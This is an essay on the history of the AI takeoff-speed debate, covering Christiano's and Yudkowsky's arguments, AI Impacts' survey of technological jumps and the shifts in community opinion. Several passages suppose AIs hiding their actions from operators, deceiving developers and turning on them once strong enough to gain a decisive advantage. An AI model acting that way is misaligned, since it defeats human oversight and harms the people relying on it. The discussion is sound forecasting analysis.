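One answer to the argument from hominids' rapid gain in scientific ability was that natural selection hadn't been favouring that ability. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote only that he didn't find this answer intuitive. In his 2021 commentary he argued that natural selection had favoured making handaxes and outwitting other humans, not nuclear engineering, yet the resulting brain was general enough to build a nuclear power station. He took this, more firmly than in 2008, as a sign that small changes in design can add a great many abilities at once. He thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance, by noting that circumstances were different this time and returning to smoothness as the default. Yudkowsky wanted a curve that related effort to results and fitted the evolutionary record, like the one he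 had attempted in 2013, but neither Christiano nor Grace offered one.

Christiano's reply shows that the human leap does not imply a leap in AI, but Yudkowsky's shows that one is possible. They still disagree about whether developers aiming at general ability will find many useful systems on the way to it. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined the chimpanzee argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and was disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little engagement. While writing, he moved slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter on the piece imagined someone breeding monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect their progress to be much smoother than the human case, while the commenter leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt.

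Nobody can run that experiment, but AI developers who train systems for general ability are doing something like it. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that large language models are somewhat closer to Christiano's path than evolution was, though he thought deeper kinds of intelligence could still appear suddenly. There was much less evidence of this kind in 2018.

A reader asked Christiano about a harder version of the argument, in which people of average intelligence have brains about the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's but are far worse at inventing technology. Christiano thought his reply still applied, though less strongly, because selection had come closer to favouring technical ability in humans. He then compared the gap with differences in running speed and with the time taken for each successive 50% increase in the land speed record. These increases came closer together than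 he expected, which seemed to undermine his point, but he posted the figures anyway.

Christiano accepted that AGI could arrive as abruptly as human intelligence did, but only if researchers badly underestimated the value of general ability and so worked only on narrow tasks. AGI might then appear as a side effect. He expected researchers to pursue general ability as soon as it was worthwhile, partly because of trends in machine-learning research.

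### A missing ingredient

Others thought AGI was waiting for a few key insights. Until the last one arrived, a machine could have abundant computing power but be unable to use it well, and afterwards it could use all of that power. Christiano called the last insight the "secret sauce". He said he knew of no really good historical case of a single insight making such a difference on a problem that many people cared about, and he asked for one. In his reading of history, people usually either found a weak version of an important insight and improved it for years, or found the insight long before anyone needed it.

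One reader suggested looking at algorithms, where a new idea can change how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For a problem with a million items, going from n² steps to n log n cuts the work from a trillion steps to about twenty million, a factor of 50,000. Christiano replied that he knew of no example with significant economic effects and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common. The reader's only example was a niche academic one that was still unpublished.

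A reading group that discussed the essay suggested matrix multiplication, saying that four insights had cut a computation from a decade to a second. But Strassen's algorithm, the classic improvement on the textbook method, is slower than that method for most matrices of reasonable size, so the example was not a clear case of the kind Christiano wanted. The failure of a few forum commenters to think of one is weak evidence that none exists, but neither side had much more evidence than this.

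Grace listed a similar argument called "one algorithm". If the method behind intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in a single step. She thought people had invented plenty of simple things without causing many jumps. She also noted that some people suspected deep learning was the one algorithm and needed only more hardware and some adjustment. On that view the step might already have happened, and what remained would normally be gradual, though not everyone agreed.

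Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought the word "discontinuity" misrepresented his position. He expected people to build AI systems in different ways, each with its own learning curve, some of them very steep. He thought a new system might "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon" soon after it began working. His example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. He pointed out that DeepMind had taken apart and rebuilt the earlier design rather than training the old program further, and that the new version learned much faster. Grace replied that she had used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous one, so Soares's scenario would count if the new system was far ahead.

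They now agreed on what to look for, but not on how often new AI designs produce such leaps. Grace's page lists AlphaZero as a possible example, with a note that AI Impacts had not investigated it. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked what Yudkowsky thought a graph of chess engine quality over time looked like, and whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump.

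### Thresholds

One argument for a fast takeoff was that an AI might suddenly become far more powerful once it could keep learning and improving indefinitely without running out of ideas. Chimpanzees probably lack this ability, and at least some humans have it. Christiano called it "universality" and replied that if it was so valuable, developers would build it early, even if the system was slow or expensive, so the first universal AIs would be poor ones.

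He also believed that people could already build a universal AI at great expense, but he didn't rest his case on this. The reading group doubted that most AI researchers would agree. Its members also recognized that nobody can trade speed for universality if nobody knows how to build a universal system at any speed. Christiano's reply about thresholds therefore works only if he was also right that there is no missing ingredient.

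Grace considered thresholds at which a small improvement makes a technology much more useful, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. She gave an economic reason to think that such thresholds rarely produce jumps in value for money. Suppose that guns become a hundred times more useful once a bullet travels faster than 500 metres a second, and that current guns manage 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. The first to succeed would make a gun that is much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump even though speed would. She acknowledged that this argument was theoretical, though nuclear weapons, at least, supported it. They brought a sudden gain in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

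Her reasoning depends on developers being able to see the threshold and competing to reach it, which is true of faster bullets but not of every ability that matters. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI's ability to hide its actions from its operators, which no customer is paying for. He added that the attacks of 11 September 2001 need not have been preceded by one a tenth the size, and that any smaller attack evidently drew a far smaller response. The economic argument gives no reason to expect smooth change in such cases.

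Christiano also discussed a possible "sonic boom", in which the AI that people use improves abruptly even though research progresses smoothly. Adapting a new AI system to each business takes time, perhaps a year. If research speeds up until one more month of it shortens that work by more than a month, everyone does better to wait for the next system than to install the current one. Christiano thought developers would avoid this by selling cruder products that needed less adaptation. The reading group noted that secrecy complicates this, because a company that releases a product early also reveals what it can do.

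Commenting on the essay in 2018, Bensinger thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about months versus years than about whether AGI would be preceded by a "proto-AGI" nearly as good in every way that affects who holds power. He often summarised MIRI's position as the view that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its invention. A takeoff of that length could be slow by Christiano's test.

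### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky had argued since 2008 that an AI able to improve itself would advance much faster than human timescales. Christiano agreed that AI would help build better AI and that this would cause runaway growth. He denied that this implied a jump, because an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. Economic output already pays for research that raises output further, and he thought AI would speed up this loop gradually. Grace added that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes fast enough to dominate everything else, and she knew of no strong reason to expect AI to be an exception.

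Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that people have no experience of a mind that can read its own source code, copy itself and experiment on the copies. He sketched a case in which DeepMind uses an AI to help build smaller AIs and then applies the next version to itself. It improves, DeepMind gives it ten times as much computing power, and the result is general enough to realise that it should hide. He said his view did not depend on this story, which he offered only to show that an AI's precursor can share 95% of its code without having a similar effect on the world.

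Christiano's answer applies more to sudden jumps than to fast, continuous progress. In 2019 one commenter pointed out that if developers release a new system every two months, a smooth but steep enough curve would still put each system far ahead of the last, and perhaps its owner far ahead of everyone else. Judging whether the curve is that steep requires numbers, which Christiano deliberately left out of most of his essay because he thought the two sides disagreed about qualitative models.

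### Which premises needed deep learning?

If the 2018 arguments depended on recent machine-learning results, people who accepted them were already responding to new evidence about AI before the scaling laws. The table lists the kind of support for each premise and when it became available. Most dates are approximate because economists and biologists had used this kind of reasoning for decades.

| Premise | Points towards | Kind of support | Available |
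|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly worse version is easier and comes first | Slow | Economic reasoning, history of technology | Well before 2000 |
| A slightly worse AGI would already transform the world | Slow | Economic reasoning | Well before 2000 |
| Large jumps are rare in all technologies | Slow | History of technology | Old cases, but AI Impacts' count dates from the 2010s |
| Natural selection did not favour technological ability in chimpanzees | Slow | Evolutionary analogy | Well before 2000 |
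| Important inventions seldom depend on one last insight | Slow | History of technology | Well before 2000 |
| Researchers will pursue general ability once it pays | Slow | Economic reasoning, trends in machine learning | Incentives before 2000, trends mostly after 2012 |
| People could already build a universal AI at great expense | Slow | Christiano's judgement, with no argument given | Unclear |
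| Competition removes most jumps in value | Slow | Economic reasoning, the case of nuclear weapons | Well before 2000 |
| A mediocre self-improver comes before a great one | Slow | Economic reasoning, growth history | In print by 2008 in a similar form |
| Deep learning may already be the one algorithm | Fast | Machine-learning results | After 2012 |
| AlphaZero was a jump | Fast | Machine-learning results | December 2017 |

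Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in a 2020 question-and-answer thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, that he thought Christiano's essay had helped to change opinion but saw no "clear reason this post couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s". He said the same of many arguments for continuous progress and noted that some had appeared more than a decade earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likewise describes the essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

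Garfinkel was right about the main argument and most of the replies, which an economist or biologist could have made in 2005. The clearest exception is Christiano's expectation that researchers would aim at general ability. They always had an incentive to, but most AI research in 2005 was on narrow problems, and a sceptic could have asked why that would change. By 2018 Christiano could point to programs that learned dozens of Atari games or several board games with one method. The expectation was important to his view, because he said he might change his mind about takeoff if it proved wrong. He also argued that AI applications had historically depended little on key insights. Deep learning strengthened that claim, but the chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 largely through fast search, already supported it.

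An essay written in 2005 would also have had fewer opposing arguments to answer. Yudkowsky had not yet published "Hard Takeoff" (2008) or his report on returns to intelligence (2013), and AlphaGo did not exist. By 2018 there was a detailed case for a fast takeoff, based partly on machine learning, and this was part of what had changed. Grace listed deep-learning results among the arguments for expecting a jump, and she and Christiano explained why such arguments were insufficient.

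New evidence therefore explains at most a small part of why Christiano's essay persuaded readers in 2018. The essay mostly made an argument, much of which was already in Hanson's posts ten years earlier. Grace's base rate did provide new evidence. The inventions behind it were old, but before AI Impacts began its search, nobody in the debate could say how many of them had brought a sudden jump in progress.

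## What did the studies of past technological jumps find, and when?

Grace argued in February 2018 that technologies rarely jump, relying on an unfinished survey by AI Impacts. The organization had been collecting cases for about three years and needed two more to finish. The findings changed considerably over that time, so what researchers could learn from them depended on when they looked.

### Collecting cases, 2014 to 2018

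AI Impacts published its first list of technological jumps, *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), on 31 December 2014. Nine days later, Grace (2015) explained on the project's blog that she wanted to know early on whether to expect gradual or abrupt progress in AI. People who forecast AI by extrapolating its current progress, or by watching how fast machines replace workers, learn a lot if AI arrives gradually and much less if it arrives abruptly. She had found "a couple of really big jumps", a couple of smaller ones, and many reported jumps that nobody had checked.

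The two big jumps were nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. In 1986 physicists discovered a new class of materials that superconduct at temperatures where theorists had thought it impossible. Grace estimated that the gain equaled about 150 years of progress at the earlier rate.

In August 2015, AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for each good new example of a large technological jump, and said it knew of two good examples and one moderate one (AI Impacts, 2015). *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported the offer in *Discover* the following month, when the list of large jumps still had two entries. The offer closed in November 2016, and a large backlog of submissions still needed checking in 2017.

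By February 2018, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and knew of several other likely cases. It named nuclear weapons, superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes", and considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. The list was short even after three years of searching and a cash reward. Grace later said she had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that there weren't many.

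### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2019) published a description of its method that June, and during the year it tried to make its case studies consistent with one another. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes three main steps:

1. Choose a measure of progress and collect its past values. For cotton gins, which remove the seeds from cotton, this could be the weight of cotton one worker cleans in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth.
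2. For each new value, decide what the trend had been up to then. The researchers treated nearly every trend as linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year).
3. Work out how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and subtract the years that actually passed.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if the result was more than ten years and large if it was more than a hundred. Because of the subtraction in the third step, a technology's catching up all at once after standing still for a century does not count as a discontinuity.

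Over about a thousand years, the power of the best explosive rose from about 0.5 to 2 times that of the same weight of TNT, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. That was a 2,250-fold increase, or about 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. Grace's 2015 estimate was 6,000 years, and the final figure in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* is about 7,000. Because each doubling took about five centuries, a small change in the estimated earlier rate moves the answer by centuries.

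The assumed shape of the curve matters far more. On a straight line, explosives gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, so the jump to nuclear weapons would equal about three million years of progress at that rate. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump whichever shape is assumed, but whether smaller jumps count as jumps at all can depend on the curve chosen.

Many past trends are so patchy that almost any new value would fall off the line, so a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend. AI Impacts called those that did "robust". It also searched specifically for jumps, collecting about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, its paid offer and searches for graphs with sudden rises, and had not finished investigating about fifty of them. It therefore warned that its rates were at best a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump.

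### The results of April 2020

Grace published AI Impacts' results in *Discontinuous progress in history* on 13 April 2020. Across 38 trends (the post's opening says 37), AI Impacts found ten events that produced robust jumps equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and five that produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the best guess at the earlier trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear to make this remarkable.

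The table lists the ten large jumps. Their sizes come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, which the group updated as results came in.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
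| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
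| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was meant to frighten people. It fired a small payload and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

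AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. Sixteen measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, and eleven had at least one large jump. Six others measured something close to the product's purpose, and these had two jumps in total, neither large. Only three were attempts to measure value for money, and the researchers found no jumps in those.

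Grace had predicted this pattern in 2018, when she argued that competition smooths out progress in whatever people care about most. Nuclear weapons are an example. On AI Impacts' rough figures, in 2014 dollars, the bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it shows no sign of a sudden fall in cost. The evidence for the general pattern is thin, though, because value is hard to measure, and Grace acknowledged that her team was more likely to have missed jumps in it.

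Some jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could compete. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as a liner. Years of gradual improvement in speed therefore showed up in the transatlantic record in a single day. Missiles were similar, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace pointed out that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump. For AI, this means that a sudden change in one measure needn't surprise people who follow the right measure, though they have to know which measure that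 is.

Grace also noticed that jumps tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, an AI system far ahead of its trend would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, leaving observers less time than the size of the first jump implied.

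Only two of the trends concerned AI. The playing strength of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the modern boom in deep learning, was a few years ahead of trend, but that trend was based on just two years of data. Grace thought two cases were too few to say whether AI behaves like other technologies.

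### The *Great Eastern*

The estimated size of a technological jump can depend heavily on the growth curve assumed, as it does for the *Great Eastern*. This steamship, designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of every kind, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. Assuming ship size grows exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

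But the navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve closer to a hyperbola. Doublings take equally long on an exponential curve, but on a hyperbola each takes less time than the last, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20 and the next 10, all the doublings fit into 80 years. The naval trend pointed to ships of infinite size in the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern*. A ship's lead over that curve could not be much longer than the time left before that date, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years. Measured against the usual curves, the navy's own ships had at least six jumps by each measure of size. Measured against the hyperbola, they had none.

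Neither curve is obviously right. The hyperbola fits the earlier ships better, but it was a poor forecast, since nobody seems to have built a larger ship for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* could be called either continuous or a four-century leap, depending on the curve. AI Impacts generally chose straight lines or exponentials and did not search for better-fitting curves, so some of its 63 events may count as jumps only because of that choice.

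### Sempere's estimate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere had already studied jumps in ship size and circumnavigation times in detail. He then used a less skewed sample than AI Impacts had, reading through the histories of 50 technologies that he considered a roughly random selection. He judged that 12 had probably seen a big jump, 9 a medium one, 11 a small one and 18 none. The 12 included printing, aviation, radar, transistors and aluminium production. Only 4 of the 50 remained when he counted just the clearest cases, so he put the chance that a technology has a big jump somewhere in its history between 8% (4 in 50) and 24% (12 in 50). For technologies that have one, he estimated the chance in any one year at about 1%.

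AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of its trends. This figure is not directly comparable with Sempere's, because he judged whole technologies himself, while AI Impacts calculated jumps in particular measures. He counted printing as a big jump, but AI Impacts found no robust jump from it, although it found that book production began to double every 43 years instead of every 104. As expected, the fairer sample gave a lower figure, but not one close to zero.

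### Christiano's test applied to the past

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, used estimates of world output going back to prehistory to check how often the world economy had failed Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. He extended the test to doublings of any length, so that growth counts as slow if each doubling in *n* years follows a complete doubling in 4*n* years or less.

He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming, apparently without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period. He found no exceptions after 3000 BC, so the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this measure.

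His result makes a fast takeoff look unusual, but two exceptions in twelve thousand years are less reassuring than they might seem, because economies have changed their growth rate dramatically only a few times, and farming was one of them. The prehistoric figures are also rough guesses at the output of people who left no records, and according to a note added in May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the page was temporarily wrong. If the figures are right, they give one clear precedent for a slow takeoff, in industry, and two for a fast one. The earlier of those two, the period that includes the beginning of farming, is less certain.

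### The 2021 argument about historical examples

In late 2021 several researchers argued at length about whether such evidence was relevant to AI. Yudkowsky objected, using the first nuclear reactor as his example, that somebody can usually find a smooth measure after the event. A reader had already made a similar objection to Sempere, writing that coronavirus cases also rose along a smooth curve and that it would be better to ask whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not been looking for excuses to call things smooth. He had counted radar as a big jump even though it went through several gradually improving versions in the Second World War, partly because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it.

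AI Impacts can give the same answer. It chose measures that it thought likely to contain jumps, so any bias in its selection probably led it to find too many. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the claim that jumps are harmless because value changes smoothly. The cost of a ton of explosive power may have been steady in 1945, but within a single morning it became possible for one aircraft to destroy a city.

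Rob Bensinger took the objection further. He thought that people estimating the impact of the first nuclear bomb should have studied physics and spent little or no time on the first steam engine or telescope. He argued that the impact of the first AGI likewise depends on how general intelligence works, whatever happened with earlier inventions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that nuclear weapons depended on "entirely new physics", which gave people a reason to expect a jump before anyone had tested a bomb. He saw nothing comparable in AI. This is an important disagreement, since Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks were doing.

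Richard Ngo suggested also using history to find out how people's predictions about technology tend to go wrong. For example, if observers tend to overrate new prototypes, forecasters should correct for that. Bensinger doubted that this bias existed and preferred to reason directly about the technology, because anyone can think of a bias that points the other way.

Christiano defended a more modest generalisation. He thought it was a strong fact about technology that doing things generally takes a lot of work, and a slightly weaker fact about society that bigger rewards attract more people. Yudkowsky replied that this left too little room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, valuable truths that hardly anyone has noticed. He thought Christiano was assuming that everyone would see the way to AGI and know it was profitable. Christiano's view allows for secrets but makes them rarer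 in fields where many people are competing. The Wright brothers found one when few people were trying to build aeroplanes and there was little money in it, so their case fits both views. Nobody could tell from a list of old inventions how crowded AI research would be just before AGI.

Shah also explained why Sempere's 24% was too high for AGI. That figure is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history, whereas a fast takeoff requires a jump near human level. AI research was also about sixty years old, so researchers might already have made the easy discoveries. With these adjustments, he thought the figure might be as low as 5%, before allowing for the chance that his whole approach was wrong.

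### What the 2018 essays could have used

By February 2018 Grace and Christiano could have used the cases of nuclear weapons and superconductors, which had been public for three years, and the count of about five jumps. The rates, the finding that jumps are concentrated in product features, the link between jumps and changes of pace, and Kokotajlo's check all came in 2020. So the historical part of the 2018 case was a short list and an impression that a longer search would add little to it.

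The longer search raised the number of jumps worth more than ten years of progress from five to 63, or 15 counting only the robust ones. Grace wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She said this was partly because the team had received better suggestions and had found jumps where it wasn't looking for them, so the earlier shortage was less informative than she had supposed. The team's more systematic method also picked up departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye, though she was less sure how much those mattered.

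Whether large jumps are rare depends on how one counts. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump, but such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend because a single one can cover a great distance. The second figure is more relevant to takeoff, because what matters is the chance that AI passes one particular point, human-level ability, in a large jump. By this measure the chance is about one in seven, which is probably too high for technology in general because the researchers picked trends that looked jumpy. It is still hard to reconcile with the "extremely low base rate" on the page of arguments that Grace had published in 2018. AI Impacts updated that page on 26 May 2020, six weeks after the full results, but it still gave the old count of about five.

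AI Impacts later looked for regularities in how major technologies arrive, and its results support both sides. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports that a new technology's first version is almost always of little practical use, as Christiano's argument requires, but that improvement after that is very quick. In the discussion of the post, its author agreed that nuclear weapons had been unusual partly because uranium and plutonium were scarce. Engineers could not learn by building a series of crude bombs, as they normally would with a new technology.

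The study of past jumps therefore cannot have done much to move researchers towards a slow takeoff. Before 2020 they had only a handful of cases from it, and the full results showed that large jumps were more common than the people running the study had believed. Researchers could still find support for the slow view in the smoother progress of things people pay for, but this only added a little data to the economic argument Grace and Christiano had already made in 2018.

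## When did the community's views shift, and who changed their mind?

The study of old inventions can't have changed many researchers' views before 2020, but opinion had already shifted by then, judging by what researchers wrote about one another between 2018 and 2020. Their remarks are less clear about whether people changed their minds or others joined the community.

### Readers of the 2018 essays

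In February 2018, Christiano thought that much of the AI safety community strongly disagreed with him. One reader wasn't sure whether he meant them too. They had associated "slow takeoff" with science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, but Christiano was describing a few years. Some of his apparent opponents may have objected to the term more than to the forecast.

Other readers wrote that the essay had changed their view. One moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because they "hadn't noticed how much chimps weren't being optimised for general intelligence". This reader had also assumed that anyone who expected a slow takeoff must underestimate how capable AI could become, but Christiano persuaded them that someone could expect both a slow takeoff and highly capable AI.

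Another reader moved the opposite way. They already knew Christiano's position and had expected an essay that took so much work to be more convincing. It also reminded them of some good arguments for a fast takeoff that they hadn't fully considered. That is a reasonable response to a disappointing argument. Suppose a reader gives slow takeoff a 50% chance and knows that its best advocate is about to publish. If a strong essay would raise that to 60%, and a weak one is equally likely, a weak one should lower it to 40%. Otherwise the reader should have changed their estimate before reading the essay. Christiano agreed, and replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

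In late 2019, LessWrong members nominated posts for a collection of the best of 2018. One member who nominated Christiano's essay wrote that it had moved them "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)", so they were forming a first opinion more than changing one. Another member made a stronger claim, but about other people, and thought the essay had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly".

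The few readers who comment on an essay are an unrepresentative group, so they can't show what the whole field believed. Their reasons are more informative. Those who moved towards slow takeoff gave arguments about chimpanzees and about the changes that weaker AI would bring before AGI arrived, neither of which depends on a result from machine learning.

### Waiting for a reply

In April 2019, the LessWrong user SoerenMind asked why nobody had answered Christiano and Grace's arguments against fast takeoff. In the fourteen months since those arguments appeared, SoerenMind had seen no established researcher publish a rebuttal longer than a comment. As more time passed without one, SoerenMind grew more doubtful that the defenders of fast takeoff were right.

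One commenter said they basically believed the arguments for a continuous takeoff and already assumed one in most of their work. They hadn't fully accepted it because they knew many others still expected a fast takeoff. Another commenter found the two 2018 pieces unconvincing and intended to write a rebuttal, but admitted that reading them had made a fast takeoff seem less likely.

Some of these people were weighing other people's opinions as well as the arguments. SoerenMind was changing position because the other side had gone quiet, while the first commenter was hesitating because many people still held the opposing view. If enough people reason like this, a view can spread quickly once a few respected researchers adopt it, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

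Rob Bensinger, who had warned that MIRI's silence did not mean agreement, gave two reasons why its researchers still disagreed. They thought AGI was more likely to need new insights, and some of them, including Soares, suspected that the world might already have more than enough computing power for AGI and lack only the method. Bensinger compared the dispute to two people arguing about a nuclear bomb before either understood nuclear physics. If one pictured improved TNT and the other a small Sun, they would disagree about how much of an improvement to expect.

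Lukas Gloor, who did not consider himself a committed defender of a hard takeoff, offered some intuitions for one. He imagined giving many copies of his 12-year-old self a thousand years, without ageing, to read the entire internet and produce something useful. He doubted they would achieve much. Copies of himself at 19 might also fail, but they had some chance of producing something extremely valuable. He suspected there was a fairly sharp point in between where the copies would become mature enough to divide the work sensibly and notice when their plan was failing. An AI that crossed a similar point might suddenly be able to teach itself from everything people have written.

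Donald Hobson offered a more mathematical argument. Let *f*(*i*) be the intelligence of the AI that a designer of intelligence *i* can build with a fixed, large amount of resources. A dog can't build anything smarter than itself, so for a dog *f*(*i*) is less than *i*. For a team of experts that builds a superintelligence, *f*(*i*) is greater than *i*. If *f* varies smoothly, then at some level in between, a designer can build exactly its equal. An AI below that level builds a worse AI, and the process dies out, while an AI above it builds a better one.

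Hobson also guessed that *f* is steep, so that a small gain in the designer's intelligence produces a gain more than ten times as large in what it builds. An AI 0.1% above the critical level would then build one 1% above it, the next would be 10% above, and the one after that would be at twice the critical level. Hobson thought a handful of such rounds could fit into a day, because he assumed that the first AI smarter than people would also be orders of magnitude faster than them. Rohin Shah replied that this sounded like assuming a hard takeoff in order to predict one.

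By the spring of 2019, at least some people working on AI safety treated continuous takeoff as their default view, and its opponents were explaining why they had not yet replied. Christiano had described the field quite differently fourteen months earlier, though a forum thread is a poor measure of how much the field had changed.

### Accounts of a change in the arguments

Around the same time, several writers noticed that people's reasons for worrying about AI were changing. Tom Adamczewski described the change in a paper he wrote in February 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute and later published unrevised. He argued that in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was likely by combining a focus on the alignment problem (the difficulty of making an AI's goals match human ones) with an assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump.

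Several steps in Bostrom's argument depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without it, one AI would not get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Developers could also learn from the failures of weaker systems. They would probably catch some of those systems trying to deceive them, which would make it harder for a later AI to behave well only until it was strong enough to turn on them.

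Adamczewski wrote that Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still worried about alignment. They expected AI systems with slightly wrong goals to spread through the economy until human values gradually lost their influence over the future. Other people had begun to worry about dangers unrelated to alignment, such as malicious use, war between great powers, and competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski couldn't always tell which argument motivated a given researcher, so his account shows that arguments without a jump had become prominent by early 2019, but not how many people believed them.

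The paper also illustrates how much later opinions appear in print than in conversation. One reader suspected that it had already circulated privately and been discussed at length. Adamczewski thanked twelve colleagues for help with earlier versions and credited many of the ideas to Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel later became the best-known witness to the shift in opinion, so his testimony and Adamczewski's are not fully independent.

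Hanson's May 2019 Overcoming Bias post, *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk*, also described a change. He recalled that he and Yudkowsky used to argue about a small team whose software might "in a weekend, explode to become a superintelligence". Now he mostly heard people worry about owners losing control of their own AIs in a competitive world with many such systems. He thought this was a weaker reason for alarm, because an owner who loses control of an AI suffers most of the damage and so has a strong incentive to prevent it.

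Hanson was in a good position to notice the change because he had known the old worry first-hand for over a decade. He was also a critic, and many of the people he was describing would probably have rejected his summary. Even a misleading summary can be evidence of a change, but it doesn't show when the change began or whether the people he was talking to in 2019 were the ones who had once feared an intelligence explosion over a weekend.

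The philosopher William MacAskill went further in a podcast interview. He thought many of the most prominent people were no longer making Bostrom's arguments, though he had no idea how many people accepted each argument. In his view, the newer arguments shared little with the older ones except their conclusion, which would be worrying because people rarely keep a conclusion after abandoning all their reasons for it.

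Sammy Martin disagreed in his 2020 essay on discontinuous progress. He thought researchers had become less confident that progress would jump but had kept most of their other assumptions. Both sides still believed that progress would be extremely fast once AI reached human level, and Martin quoted Christiano saying so. They disagreed about the period before that, because Christiano expected progress to speed up earlier than Bostrom did, and so expected AI to reach human level sooner. According to Martin, Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about self-improving machines establishes that growth will be very fast after a certain point, which someone who expects a slow takeoff can accept.

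Martin's reading fits the documents better than MacAskill's. In 2018 Christiano defended slow takeoff while predicting runaway growth, and he never denied that AI would improve itself. On Martin's reading, the change of opinion was also narrower than the phrase "from fast to slow" suggests, because someone could stop expecting a sudden jump in 2018 and still expect the final stage to take months. Martin thought the loss of confidence was justified, largely for the reasons Christiano had given in 2018.

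### Garfinkel, Daniel and Shah

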